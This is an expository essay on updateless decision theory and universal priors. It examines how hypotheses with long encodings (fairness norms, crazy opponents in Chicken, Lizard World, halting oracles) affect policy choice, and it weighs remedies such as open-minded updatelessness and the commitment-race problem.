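The assumption that a crazy opponent takes 20 bits more to describe than a normal one may be wrong. "Always dare" is about as short as a program can be, while a normal opponent's program has to predict Alice and work out his best response. A universal prior could easily give the crazy opponent the larger weight. It may take more bits to explain how a world came to contain him, but Macé and colleagues suggest that evolution might give someone a preference for crashing in games like this.

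They consider other cases more plausible, such as an opponent who has committed himself on the basis of ideas about fairness that Alice hasn't conceived of. Such a fairness norm might refer to past contributions, promises, needs and precedents in a way that no short program captures, so its encoding could be very long.

Suppose many such norms imply that Alice should give way, and their followers would rather crash than accept anything else. Each norm takes 20 more bits to describe than the normal opponent. If there are 2^17 of them (about 131,000), their total weight is 2^17 × 2^−20, or 1/8 of the normal opponent's, so p is 1/9. Always daring now has an expected utility of about −1.11, so Alice plans to give way.

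As with the engineer's constant, Alice doesn't need to know which norm her opponent follows, because her best response is the same for all of them. No single norm noticeably affects her choice, but together they change it. She would do the same if she had never thought of any particular norm but gave a probability of 1/9 to "he will dare for some reason I haven't thought of".

Another norm is also 20 bits longer, and its followers demand something that costs Alice 5 instead of 1. If she refuses, they crash and she loses 10, so meeting the demand would save her 5 against a follower. But if she planned to meet it, a normal opponent would make the same demand, and she would lose 5 to him instead of 1. The plan is worthwhile only if the new norm's weight is more than 4/5 of the normal opponent's. It is about a million times smaller, so she refuses.

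The same reasoning works for other demands. If Alice already meets demands that lose her s, planning to meet demands of t as well makes her t − s worse off against a normal opponent and 10 − t better off against those who really insist on t. The plan is therefore worthwhile only if the norms that demand t have a total weight of more than (t − s)/(10 − t) times the normal opponent's.

| Demands Alice already meets | New demand | Weight needed, as a multiple of the normal opponent's |
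|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.11 |
| up to 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| up to 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| up to 1 | 9 | 8 |

These are ordinary numbers, while the weight of a single norm halves with every bit added to its description. Alice refuses a norm that demands 5 if its description is more than a third of a bit longer than that of a normal opponent, unless other norms make the same demand.

Even a full explanation of the opponent's norm doesn't help. An updating agent would treat it as strong evidence, but a normal opponent can predict which speech would make Alice give way and deliver it himself.

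### How common coupling is

Coupling may matter even though few people will ever meet Omega or a perfect predictor. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. They prove that under a universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information, which means that learning about one gives you information about the other.

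A universe with similar agents is simpler to describe than one with unrelated agents. If an agent takes 1,000 bits to specify, two copies of it take little more than 1,000 bits, while two unrelated agents of that length take about 2,000. The prior therefore gives the copy nearly 2^1000 times the weight of any particular unrelated agent. But there may be close to 2^1000 such agents, so together they can weigh about as much as the copy.

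Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two identical copies of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that recognises the similarity can expect its copy to choose as it does, so it has a reason to cooperate.

The theorem shows that an agent with a universal prior can't assume there is no coupling at all, but it doesn't show that c is large in any given choice. Your decision to take an umbrella when you see clouds may be correlated with what similar people do, but their decisions rarely change how useful the umbrella is to you. The same is true of most choices in engineering and medicine. Coupling matters most when others gain by predicting you, as in bargaining, threats and promises.

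### Lizard World

Abram Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* argues, conversely, that odd hypotheses may have too much influence on an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose your prior gives you a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and will reward you greatly if your policy is the one an updating agent would follow.

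You then find yourself on Earth, where Omega asks you for $100. On Earth, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but it would lose you the reward in Lizard World. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses to pay, even though it can see that it is on Earth.

When people say that an updateless agent pays Omega, they assume that nothing else in its prior affects the choice. Demski finds this implausible for a broad prior such as Solomonoff's. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what world it is in, but such a prior contains many strange worlds whose inhabitants might care about its policy.

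The same condition explains both this case and Alice's, where a strange hypothesis had too little influence, because what matters is how the weights compare. Suppose Earth takes 1,000 bits to describe and Lizard World, which is simpler, takes only 900. Lizard World then has about 10^30 times the weight of Earth. A reward from the lizards worth less than 10^−26 dollars would be enough to make the agent refuse Omega, whereas Pascal's mugger has to promise something enormous.

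An updating agent rules out Lizard World as soon as it looks around, but an updateless agent keeps Lizard World at its initial weight in every choice that the lizards care about. In those choices, it acts as if it had never considered that it might be on Earth, even though it knows that it is.

Lizards with the opposite taste would cancel these out only if the two kinds had equal weights, and nothing guarantees that. The gap of 100 bits may also be misleading, since it is the gap between two individual programs. Many programs describe worlds in which Omega makes its offer, and many describe worlds with interfering lizards, so the total weights could be much closer together. Nobody has calculated either total, so we can't say which problem an agent with a universal prior would have.

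### Whether the agent has a good reason

Demski considers the objection that an updateless agent departs from the best response to its situation only when it has a good reason, which is the effect on other branches. He replies that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. When we set up a decision problem, we stipulate that the prior is right, for example that Omega's coin is fair, but a real agent has no assurance that its prior is right.

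The reply is more convincing the longer the agent keeps paying for a branch that didn't occur. In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. The ratio of costs to benefits never changes, so an updateless agent that pays once will pay forever. After a hundred weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch it has known to be unreal since the first week. Demski also describes a version that uses a digit of π instead of a coin, so the agent keeps paying for the sake of an outcome that is mathematically impossible.

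In the coin case, it is at least sensible for the agent to believe beforehand that it would win half the time. Alice's weights are harder to defend. A different reference machine could easily make the crazy opponent 20 bits shorter relative to the normal one, and she would then plan to give way. An updating agent needn't worry much about such a change, because 20 bits of evidence make up for it, but an updateless agent's behavior in a coupled game may depend on the choice of machine forever.

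When an agent chooses its policy, it has no better guide than its own prior, as the objector could point out. It follows that the agent can be no more confident in its policy than in the prior's weights, but not that it should never replace the prior.

### What a prior leaves out

An updateless agent can respond to information, but it has to decide in advance which of its future actions may depend on what it learns. If they depend on too much of what it learns, others can exploit it, as a normal opponent exploits Alice if she gives way to dares. If they depend on too little, it crashes into people it could have recognised.

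The agent makes this decision using its current prior, and any prior that a real agent can work with will leave out much that matters. Omissions are especially likely when other agents are involved, since each may have its own norms and its own theory about everyone else. The agent may not be able to wait for a better prior. Macé and colleagues point out that in Chicken, the first driver to commit visibly has an advantage, so agents may feel pressure to commit before they have thought of the relevant possibilities.

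The ideal universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, which solves this problem for uncoupled choices. Suppose a 1,000-bit hypothesis about the weather is true. An agent that considers only programs of up to 60 bits will never learn it, but the policy of an agent with the full universal prior already contains the right response to the evidence.

If an opponent instead follows a 1,000-bit norm of fairness, the two agents may well act the same way. Suppose no other norm makes the same demand, and a normal opponent takes only a few bits to describe. Even if meeting the demand would lose the agent only 1 unit, the second agent would give in only on evidence that a normal opponent had less than about one chance in 10^300 of faking, and no document, witness or laboratory test is that reliable.

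## Whether there are concepts without a short encoding

Alice refused the fairness norm with the longer encoding because it took 20 bits more to describe than a normal opponent. This assumes that the norm has no short encoding. The fourth premise of the argument for de facto unawareness is the more general claim that some hypotheses that matter have only long encodings. It is easy to prove that some hypotheses have only long encodings, but much harder to show that any particular concept, such as a norm of fairness, has no short one.

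### Counting programs

At most two programs are one bit long, at most four are two bits long, and so on, so there are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits. Each program produces at most one string, and there are 2^n strings of n bits, so at least one of those strings has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

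*Around Kolmogorov complexity* includes the question of why you shouldn't buy a program that supposedly compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90 per cent of its size. There are 2^1000 files of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^901 possible compressed versions of 900 bits or less. Two files can't share a compressed version, since you couldn't tell which one to restore. So fewer than one in 10^29 of these files can be compressed that much.

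The same is true of concepts, if we think of a concept as a rule that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that don't. Suppose we describe each case by answering ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible cases, so a rule is a string of 1,024 verdicts, one for each case, and nearly all of the 2^1024 possible rules take about a thousand bits to encode. With 40 questions there are about a trillion cases, and a typical rule takes about a trillion bits.

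But a typical rule is of little interest, because it includes one case and excludes another that differs in a single answer, for no reason. The rules people use, such as "most of the answers are yes", settle many cases at once, which also makes them short. Counting therefore proves that some rules need long encodings, but almost all the rules it counts are arbitrary tables, and the concepts that matter may not need long encodings.

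### From Berry's paradox to Chaitin's theorem

"The least number not describable in n bits" seems to be a short description of a number that is supposed to have none. Bertrand Russell published this paradox and credited it to G. G. Berry. *Randomness?* (2019) gives a version with words in place of bits and points out that avoiding the paradox requires a precise definition of "description".

The solution is the same as for the earlier phrase about a trillion bits. Only finitely many programs are shorter than n bits, so there is a least number that none of them prints. The phrase describes this number but is not a program that prints it, so the number still has only long encodings.

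Chaitin's 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox* explains how he turned the paradox into a theorem. He starts with a formal theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules with a mechanical procedure for checking proofs. He then considers the first number that the theory *proves* to have no program shorter than N bits. A machine can look for this number by checking all possible proofs in order of length until it finds a valid proof that some number needs at least N bits.

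This search program needs to contain only the proof checker and the number N. If the checker takes c bits, the whole program takes about log₂ N + c bits. Suppose c is 5,000 and N is 6,000. Writing 6,000 in binary takes 13 digits, so if the search found a proof, a program of about 5,013 bits would print a number that the theory had proved to need at least 6,000 bits. This can't happen if the theory proves only true statements, so no such proof exists.

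*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) notes that this search doesn't look for Berry's number. It would stop at the first number in the list of proofs, which need not be the smallest.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as an example. If the complexity of ZFC is 5,000 bits, the overwhelming majority of 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000 bits, but ZFC can't prove this for any of them. Kritchman and Raz state in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) that the exact limit depends on both the theory and the programming language.

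For most natural choices, *Around Kolmogorov complexity* puts the limit on provable complexity at no more than roughly 100,000 bits. If you toss a coin a million times and record the results, the complexity of the string will almost certainly be greater than 100,000, but you can't prove this in ordinary set theory. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that one can compute such a limit from the theory, but that no single algorithm can produce, for every such theory, a string whose complexity exceeds the limit, although enough coin tosses almost certainly will.

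This means that someone could prove that fairness has a short encoding by producing one, but nobody could prove that it needs a million bits, even if it does. With the coin tosses, they could at least point out that a random string has less than a one in a million chance of being compressible by more than 20 bits. Nobody chose the concept of fairness by tossing coins, so the main evidence for a long encoding is that moral philosophers and lawyers have looked for a short statement of it and not found one. This is some evidence, but they have tried only a tiny share of the possible programs.

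However, the fourth premise may not need such a long encoding. A hypothesis would often be negligible if its encoding were 50 bits longer than its rivals'. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a concept needs more than 50 bits, because it applies only above a limit that is probably in the thousands of bits.

### Choosing the machine to suit the concept

One could object that a long encoding results only from the choice of reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that every string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine.

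Suppose the shortest encoding of a hypothesis h is 10,000 bits on the original machine. We can build a new machine that reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, the machine runs h. If it is 1, the machine passes the rest of the input to the original machine. The new machine is still universal, because it can run every program the original can. But h now has a weight of 1/2, and every other hypothesis keeps at least half its old weight.

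The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of machine can matter. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* explains its proof by comparison with a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes its own decompression program. To run a program for machine V on machine U, you put an interpreter for V in front of it. Therefore

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every h.

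In our example, the new machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the original. But for the original to imitate the new one, the interpreter has to contain h, so c is about 10,000 bits, which is as large as the encoding in dispute. The theorem then guarantees only that a concept with a one-bit encoding on the new machine has an encoding of at most about 10,001 bits on the original.

Rathmanner and Hutter call such machines pathological, and compare them to a computer with a long arbitrary number built into its hardware. They suggest that a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts, which would exclude the machine with h built in. But they admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular.

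The test also depends on how short an interpreter has to be. If 200 bits is short enough, the test may allow a machine that gives a one-bit code to a hypothesis that previously needed 150 bits. That multiplies its weight by more than 10^44. The choice of a 200-bit interpreter can therefore determine the answer to almost any question about which hypotheses are negligible, even though 200 bits seems short compared with a real compiler.

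Even a very short interpreter can reverse a prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if observed before a certain time, and otherwise blue. We can build a similar "gruesome" machine whose basic symbols are G, which stands for 0 in the first ten places and 1 afterwards, and B, which stands for 1 in the first ten places and 0 afterwards.

On an ordinary machine, "print 0 forever" is a shorter program than "print 0 ten times, then 1 forever". The gruesome machine instead uses the symbols G, which means 0 for the first ten places and 1 after that, and B, which means the reverse. On that machine, the second sequence is "print G forever", and the first is the longer "print G ten times, then B forever". After ten zeros, an agent with the ordinary machine therefore expects another 0, while an agent with the gruesome machine may expect a 1. Each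 machine can imitate the other with a short program that counts to ten and swaps the symbols, so we can't use the interpreter's length to decide which machine is natural.

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, since the predictions become independent of it as observations accumulate. This is a good defense of an agent that updates, but not of an updateless agent in a coupled game like Alice's.

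The objection shows that "this concept has no short encoding" is incomplete until we name a machine, but not that every concept has a short encoding. By Kraft's inequality, at most 1,024 hypotheses can have encodings of ten bits or less, whichever machine we choose. Another machine would change which concepts have long encodings, but the limit would be the same.

Giving h a one-bit code would also not help with a concept that nobody has thought of, because the engineer who assigns the code must already be aware of h. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a machine with an absurd bias towards one string would require previous knowledge of that string.

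### A page of English

Another objection is that any concept someone can explain on a page must have a short encoding, at least for a person who knows the language. The precise version of this idea in algorithmic information theory is the conditional complexity K(h|L), the length of the shortest program that produces h when the machine also receives L as an input. Here L could be everything a reader needs to understand English.

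Conditional encodings can be much shorter. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of an environment that repeatedly shows the same image, which has a complexity of about a million bits. The environment is about as complex as the image, but if the machine already has a copy of the image, a short program that repeats it is enough.

However, a page of about 3,000 characters isn't short in this sense. Suppose a very good code, which uses everything predictable about English, needs one bit per character. The page then takes 3,000 bits, which corresponds to a weight of about 1 in 10^903.

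The universal prior also doesn't start with a knowledge of English, so a program that uses the page has to encode the language as well:

K(h) ≤ K(L) + K(h|L) + a constant.

If the vocabulary, grammar and common knowledge took ten million bits, the encoding that uses English would be 10,003,000 bits long. K(h) might be much smaller, because there may be a shorter program for h that doesn't use English. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* proves that, for any fixed L, conditioning on L changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. As with the choice of machine, the constant may be enormous, since it depends on how complex L is.

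The length of a language's encoding doesn't always matter. If two rival hypotheses both need English, it adds the same length to both, and the ratio of their weights depends only on what each adds beyond that. But a norm of fairness that relies on words like "promise" and "need" may be competing with the hypothesis of an ordinary opponent who cares only about a few numbers in a payoff table. In that case, only the norm's encoding has to include the language, because arithmetic is enough to describe its rival.

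An agent that has read a lot of English can encode a new page as a short addition to what it has seen. In a coupled game, however, an updateless agent leaves the norm at its initial weight. Unless the agent's prior included knowledge of English from the start, that weight is lower because the norm's encoding must also describe the language.

### How short an encoding has to be

Whether a hypothesis can affect a choice before there is any evidence for it depends on how much longer its encoding is than those of its rivals, not on whether it is short in the everyday sense that people can read it in a minute. Suppose a hypothesis has one main rival, and the agent's best option depends on which of the two is true. By the earlier condition for a single choice, the hypothesis changes the choice only if the gain from switching if it is true is large enough, compared with the loss if the rival is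 true, to make up for the difference in weight.

| Extra length | In English, at one bit a character | Ratio of gain to loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | a word or two | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | about six words | about a billion |
| 100 bits | a sentence | about 10^30 |
| 3,000 bits | a page | about 10^903 |

In most ordinary decisions, the ratio of gain to loss is far below a billion. A hypothesis that needs six more words than its rival is therefore usually negligible at the outset, even though six words is not a long explanation. In Alice's game, an even smaller difference, a third of a bit, could decide whether she met a demand.

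The relative weight of two hypotheses depends on the difference between their lengths, not on their total length. Two theories of the weather might each take about 10,000 bits, most of which describe the laws of physics that they share. If they differ by only three bits, the longer one has an eighth of the other's weight, and an agent should take both seriously. So the argument needs more than the premise that some hypotheses have only long encodings. Those hypotheses must be tens of bits longer than the rivals that support a different action, and the gap must remain large after counting the weight of other hypotheses that support the same action.

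That condition is much easier to meet. A norm with a few exceptions could easily be 30 bits longer than one without them, even if both have fairly short encodings on a reasonable machine. But whether the condition is met depends more on the choice of machine, because a 30-bit difference may disappear or change sign on another machine with a short interpreter. Arbitrary tables are the most secure examples of long encodings, but they matter little, and we can say least about the difference in length for the examples that matter most.

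### Physical laws plus a location

A more ambitious argument is that every concept anyone has ever had must have a fairly short encoding. A program could contain the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, simulate the universe from them, and read the concept from the place where somebody wrote it down.

We can estimate this program's length by dividing space and time into cells one Planck length wide and one Planck time long, the smallest scales that physicists usually consider meaningful. The observable universe contains about 10^185 Planck volumes, and about 10^61 Planck times have passed since the Big Bang. That makes roughly 10^246 cells, so picking one takes about 820 bits, and picking a second to mark the end of the text takes another 820. If the laws and the initial state took 1,000 bits, the total would be 2,640 bits, plus some instructions for reading letters from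 an arrangement of particles.

This greatly shortens the encoding of long texts. A library of a billion characters would need no more bits than a single page, and neither would the language that seemed to need ten million. But the weight would still be tiny, about 1 in 10^795 for an encoding of 2,640 bits, and even the 820 bits for a single location reduce it to about 1 in 10^247. The argument limits how long the encoding can be, but the limit is far above the tens of bits that usually matter.

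The limit also depends on whether physical events are truly random. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, describes a universe in which an algorithm computes each state from the previous state and some noise. If the noise is random, any program that reproduces a particular history of that universe has to include the noise. A program that found a notebook of a million coin tosses this way would need about a million bits for the tosses alone, even though the notebook is part of our universe. To encode an ordinary text this way, a program would similarly have to include the random events that led to it, unless writing out the text directly was shorter.

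Schmidhuber prefers the possibility that the noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random. He argues that quantum physics doesn't rule this out. If the noise does come from such a generator, the million coin tosses have an encoding of a few thousand bits, although nobody would have a practical way to find it. The earlier claim that the string almost certainly has high complexity assumed that the tosses were really random.

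Even then, the argument applies only to concepts that occur somewhere. Two cells of space and time can mark out at most about 10^492 texts, but there are about 10^3010 strings of 10,000 bits, so nearly all of those strings appear nowhere in the universe. This limitation is serious if we are worried about possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Finding a text is also different from supposing that it is true. Our universe contains many novels about dragons, and a program could run the laws of physics and print one of them. But if dragons existed, an observer would have some chance of seeing one. A program that expressed this hypothesis would have to treat the novel as a description of the world and turn it into probabilities for observations. It might simulate a reader and work out what the reader would expect if the story were true, but finding the reader and posing the question would take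 more bits. The novel also doesn't specify how many dragons there are or where they live, so it is closer to a statement that many programs satisfy than to a single hypothesis.

The argument works better when the concept helps explain someone's behavior. Suppose the laws of physics produce an opponent with an intricate norm of fairness in his head. A program that runs those laws already predicts what he will do, without a separate description of the norm. The hypothesis that he follows the norm may then need no more bits than a rival hypothesis about the same universe, and perhaps fewer, because the rival must include an explanation of why he doesn't follow it.

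If so, the length of the norm could greatly exaggerate how improbable its followers are. But that depends on how many random events it took to produce the norm, and on whether similar laws would produce normal opponents more often. It would also help only an agent that can calculate with the laws of the whole universe. A real agent would have to represent the norm more directly, so the norm's full length would matter.

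### Hypotheses that no program can express

Some hypotheses have no encoding at all, unlike the concepts discussed so far, which all have one, even if it is very long. An example is the hypothesis "this box is a halting oracle". A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, so the hypothesis is not computable, and the universal prior gives it no weight of its own.

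Wei Dai argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that we can't solve this problem just by allowing more hypotheses. Suppose we replace programs with descriptions in a powerful formal logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. If an alien claimed to have a device that identifies all the true sentences of that logic, the new prior would give the claim a probability of zero, because the logic can't describe the device. Dai thinks we would give the claim a small positive probability. A stronger logic could describe this device, but not the corresponding device for its own sentences.

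Schmidhuber gets a larger class of describable objects by considering machines that can revise their output. He counts an object as describable if some program eventually gets each bit right and stops changing it. A halting oracle is describable in this sense. A machine can begin with the answer "never stops" for every program, run all the programs in parallel, and change an answer to "stops" when a program does. It revises each answer at most once, though you can't generally tell whether a "never stops" answer is final. But there are still no more describable objects than finite programs, and Schmidhuber notes that most real numbers have no such description.

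Dai also has an argument based on Berry's paradox. For any probability distribution P, "the first object whose probability under P is below 1/3↑↑↑3" is a short description of some object x. (The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.) Because the description is short, Dai thinks a correct version of Occam's razor should give x a much higher probability than P does. Since the argument works for any P, no distribution would be correct.

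A commenter replies that Solomonoff's theory wouldn't count this as a description, because it can't be used to compute x. This is correct for the universal prior, because its probabilities can be approximated only from below, so no general procedure can confirm that the probability of x will stay under the threshold. If P is computable, however, the phrase does give a program for x. Unless P is extremely complicated, the argument then shows that P gives far too little weight to an object with a short encoding, and so isn't universal.

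Dai answers the commenter by asking how we can be sure that physics is computable. If it isn't, someone might build a device that finds x and shows it to us. The strength of this objection depends on how seriously we take that possibility. Another commenter would rather assume no relevant physics is uncomputable, and a third says that if someone did build the device, we should change our definition of what is computable. But that would mean changing the prior after the fact, as Ana must when she learns about en passant, and the prior provides no rule for doing so.

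The best reply is that an agent can often predict the observable consequences of an uncomputable hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. A very simple program can learn to predict the coin, even though no program can specify the number exactly. After s heads in n tosses, the program gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, that probability is 601/1,002, or very nearly 0.6.

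They prove that if some computable predictor does well in an environment, the mixture M also does well, even if the environment is uncomputable. M's total expected loss, which grows as M gives the observations less probability, exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the length of the predictor's shortest encoding.

An agent could therefore learn to trust a halting oracle in practice. Suppose it asks the oracle about many programs and then runs them. Every program with the answer "never stops" is still running when the agent gives up, and programs with the answer "stops" often stop before then. A simple rule can predict these results by treating the oracle's answers as correct, even though it can't predict the answers themselves. This rule is computable, so M will predict about as well given enough evidence.

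The prior still cannot represent the claim that the box is right about every program, even those nobody will ever check. This makes no difference to an agent that cares only about what it will observe, but it could matter to one that wants to know the mathematical truth. The example of the two levers also showed that a guarantee about predictions does not extend to choices.

However, having no encoding can be less of a handicap than having a long one. Suppose an agent will ask the halting oracle only about the first million programs on some list. Another program can give all the same answers if it contains the number of those programs that eventually stop. It runs the million side by side until that many have stopped, then reports that the rest never will. The number takes at most 20 binary digits, or just under 30 bits in a self-delimiting code, and the program also needs some fixed instructions.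 The oracle itself has no prior weight, but this program could easily have far more weight than a fairness norm with 10,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions.

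## Proposed remedies and their costs

An updateless agent starts with almost no weight on a fairness norm that has 10,000 bits of arbitrary exceptions, and it may never give the norm more, even when bargaining with someone who follows it. The agent could change its prior, change its rule for choosing policies, or learn more before it commits to either. Each remedy gives some neglected hypotheses more influence, but may also make the agent lose deals between branches, like the one in the counterfactual mugging.

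### The case for doing nothing

One view is that no remedy is needed. Alice planned to dare in Chicken because she had considered crazy opponents and judged that, at one in a million, they were too rare to matter. If she had never thought of crazy opponents, she would have made the same plan without judging how likely they were.

A critic in the dialogue that ends *In defense of open minded UDT* says that an agent has to trust its own prior because the prior is its most accurate description of reality. He cites Ben Levinstein's argument that an agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they would be for its later decisions will usually rate its own highest. This is true of Alice. If she acted as though one opponent in five were crazy, she would give way, which by her own prior would lower her expected payoff by almost 1 per game.

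Demski replies that the argument works only if the agent can write out the alternative beliefs in full. You can think that a doctor's opinion about your illness is more accurate than yours without knowing what the doctor thinks. Similarly, Alice could trust an instructor who has watched thousands of games, and plan to adopt whatever probability he gives her. The critic answers that this is ordinary learning from a report, so it doesn't require a new prior.

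The critic is right about the instructor, provided that opponents can't influence what he says. Alice can plan from the start to give way if he reports that one driver in five is crazy. The plan does her no harm if there are no crazy drivers, because he would then never say so. But Demski points out that an agent may not be able to represent every set of beliefs that a better-informed adviser, or its own later self, might have. It can then be easier to adopt the new beliefs than to work out in advance how to respond to each possible set.

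Demski also asks what prior we should give a machine that already has the correct human utility function and chooses its policies updatelessly. The critic suggests our own prior. A broader prior would make the machine sacrifice utility for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and one with too much knowledge built in would make it refuse deals we would endorse. But we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we had narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on an equal mixture of them would be catastrophic as judged by the right one. The critic agrees that the machine should then find out which candidate is right and update on the answer. Demski says people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior to endorse.

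This is a good reason to doubt that every tiny weight is a considered judgment. Alice's one in a million came from a 20-bit difference on one reference machine, not from counting drivers.

### Revising the prior when awareness grows

Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior without updating on everything it sees. Macé and colleagues contrast it with closed-minded updatelessness, in which the agent ignores any growth in its awareness and keeps to its plan. But a closed-minded agent may be unable to keep to its plan, because if it becomes aware of a rule that forbids its next planned move, the plan no longer specifies what to do.

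In the version they prefer, the agent does two things whenever its awareness grows:

1. It replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, over all the possibilities it can now conceive of.
2. Among the policies that are consistent with what it has already done, it follows the one that is best by this revised prior.

Suppose Alice has thought only of normal opponents, so she plans to dare and is certain that her opponent will swerve. He dares, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. She believes that she should have given equal probabilities to both types of opponent, so her revised prior gives each type 1/2. Always daring now has an expected utility of −5 and planning to give way has one of −1, so she gives way.

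This differs from updating on the dare. Suppose Alice thinks she should have given crazy opponents a probability of 5 per cent. The open-minded Alice compares −0.5 for daring with −1 for giving way, as she should have done before the game, and dares. An updating Alice would see the dare, conclude that her opponent was probably crazy, and give way.

### How an opponent can profit from her awareness

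Suppose Alice's revised prior would be 1/2 and a normal opponent can predict this. He knows that if he dares, she will think of crazy opponents and swerve. So he dares, and she loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if two conditions hold for some prior and some type of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policies the agent then considers best do strictly worse against that adversary than those it considered best before. The agent judges both sets of policies from its new state of awareness.

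Another remedy is an unexploitable version of open-minded updatelessness. The agent revises its policy as in the original version, unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies it would have accepted before its awareness grew. Alice would therefore dare against everyone, and a normal opponent would gain nothing by daring.

With a revised prior of 1/2 on a crazy opponent, this protection lowers Alice's expected utility from −1 to −5, because it saves her 1 against a normal opponent but loses her an extra 9 against a crazy one. Macé and colleagues prefer the first version because they think the second gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she has to accept that some opponents will take advantage of it. The two versions agree whenever the revised probability of a crazy opponent is below 1/10, because she then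 dares under both.

### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls the pressure on agents to commit early a commitment race. He objects that open-minded updatelessness doesn't end the race, because agents can influence each other's revised priors. If you commit to a strange strategy I had never thought of, I may add it to my prior with a substantial probability, and then find that I should have planned to give in to it. You therefore have a reason to commit before I commit to something of my own.

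Macé and colleagues answer that if Alice had been aware of crazy opponents from the start, she would have planned to give way, and normal opponents would have taken advantage of that too. So making her aware leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. Others have a reason to bring up only possibilities she would have wanted to consider from the start. If she refuses to revise, she has to keep commitments she made when she understood the game less well.

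The answer is convincing if her revised prior doesn't depend on which types her opponents choose to describe to her. It might depend on them if she divides her probability equally among the types she has thought of. Suppose she knows only the normal type, and a normal opponent describes nine different crazy ones. The crazy types now have a total probability of 9/10, although she has learned nothing about how common they are. If she instead sets her prior by how often each type is likely to arise, describing more crazy types gains him much less.

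Kokotajlo thinks a reconstructed prior is plausibly harder to influence than ordinary updated beliefs, but he wants to know how much of the problem this removes. He also points out that agents come up with hypotheses by reasoning as well as by observation, so they may still race to commit even if they never update on anything they observe.

An agent can also have reasons to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues list three: keeping to a known plan may take less computation, the agent may fear acquiring beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, and others may treat it differently if its policy is fixed. For example, they may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

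### The missing trigger

Awareness growth prompts an open-minded agent to revise its prior. An ideal agent with the universal prior already has every computable hypothesis, so it never becomes aware of a new one and never has this reason to revise. Macé and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definition.

Suppose two Alices both plan to dare. One has never thought of crazy opponents. The other has the full universal prior and has given them a probability of one in a million from the start. When the opponent dares, the first Alice becomes aware of a new possibility, revises its probability to 1/2 and gives way. The second was already aware of the possibility, so this remedy isn't available to her, and she keeps to her plan and crashes.

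The first Alice avoids the crash only because of how she sets her revised prior. If she used the universal formula, as Rathmanner and Hutter recommend for new hypotheses, she would get the same one-in-a-million prior and crash too. The remedy therefore faces two obstacles. An agent with the full universal prior never meets the trigger for revising its prior, and an approximation that does meet it can still give the hypothesis the same negligible weight.

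We could drop the trigger and have the second Alice reconsider her policy every morning, but as long as her weights stayed the same, she would keep reaching the same answer. We could also let her revise whenever evidence makes an improbable hypothesis much more probable. But she would then be updating again, so a normal opponent could dare in order to make the crazy hypothesis look probable, and she would give way.

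The one advantage of her position is that a normal opponent can't exploit her by making her aware of something, because she has already considered everything he could describe. The disadvantage, as for the agent with the unexploitable rule, comes when she meets an opponent who really is crazy.

### Better principles for setting priors

Macé and colleagues also suggest that an agent should be able to revisit its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting priors. This second trigger can apply even to an agent that already has every hypothesis, because the new principles change the weights of its hypotheses without adding any.

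For example, they mention that Alice might set her prior by thinking about the evolutionary processes that shape her opponents. Suppose she concludes that these processes make one driver in five crazy. Her expected utility is then −2 if she dares and −1 if she gives way, so she changes her plan. She does this without thinking of any new kind of opponent or updating on the dare.

This fills the gap in principle, but the universal prior doesn't determine when she should use it. The new plan is much worse than the old one by her old prior, so she needs another standard for preferring the evolutionary principle, such as a philosophical argument she finds convincing. Demski similarly concludes that choosing a prior for an updateless agent requires a standard beyond accuracy. Macé and colleagues say it isn't clear that reasonable principles of this kind exist.

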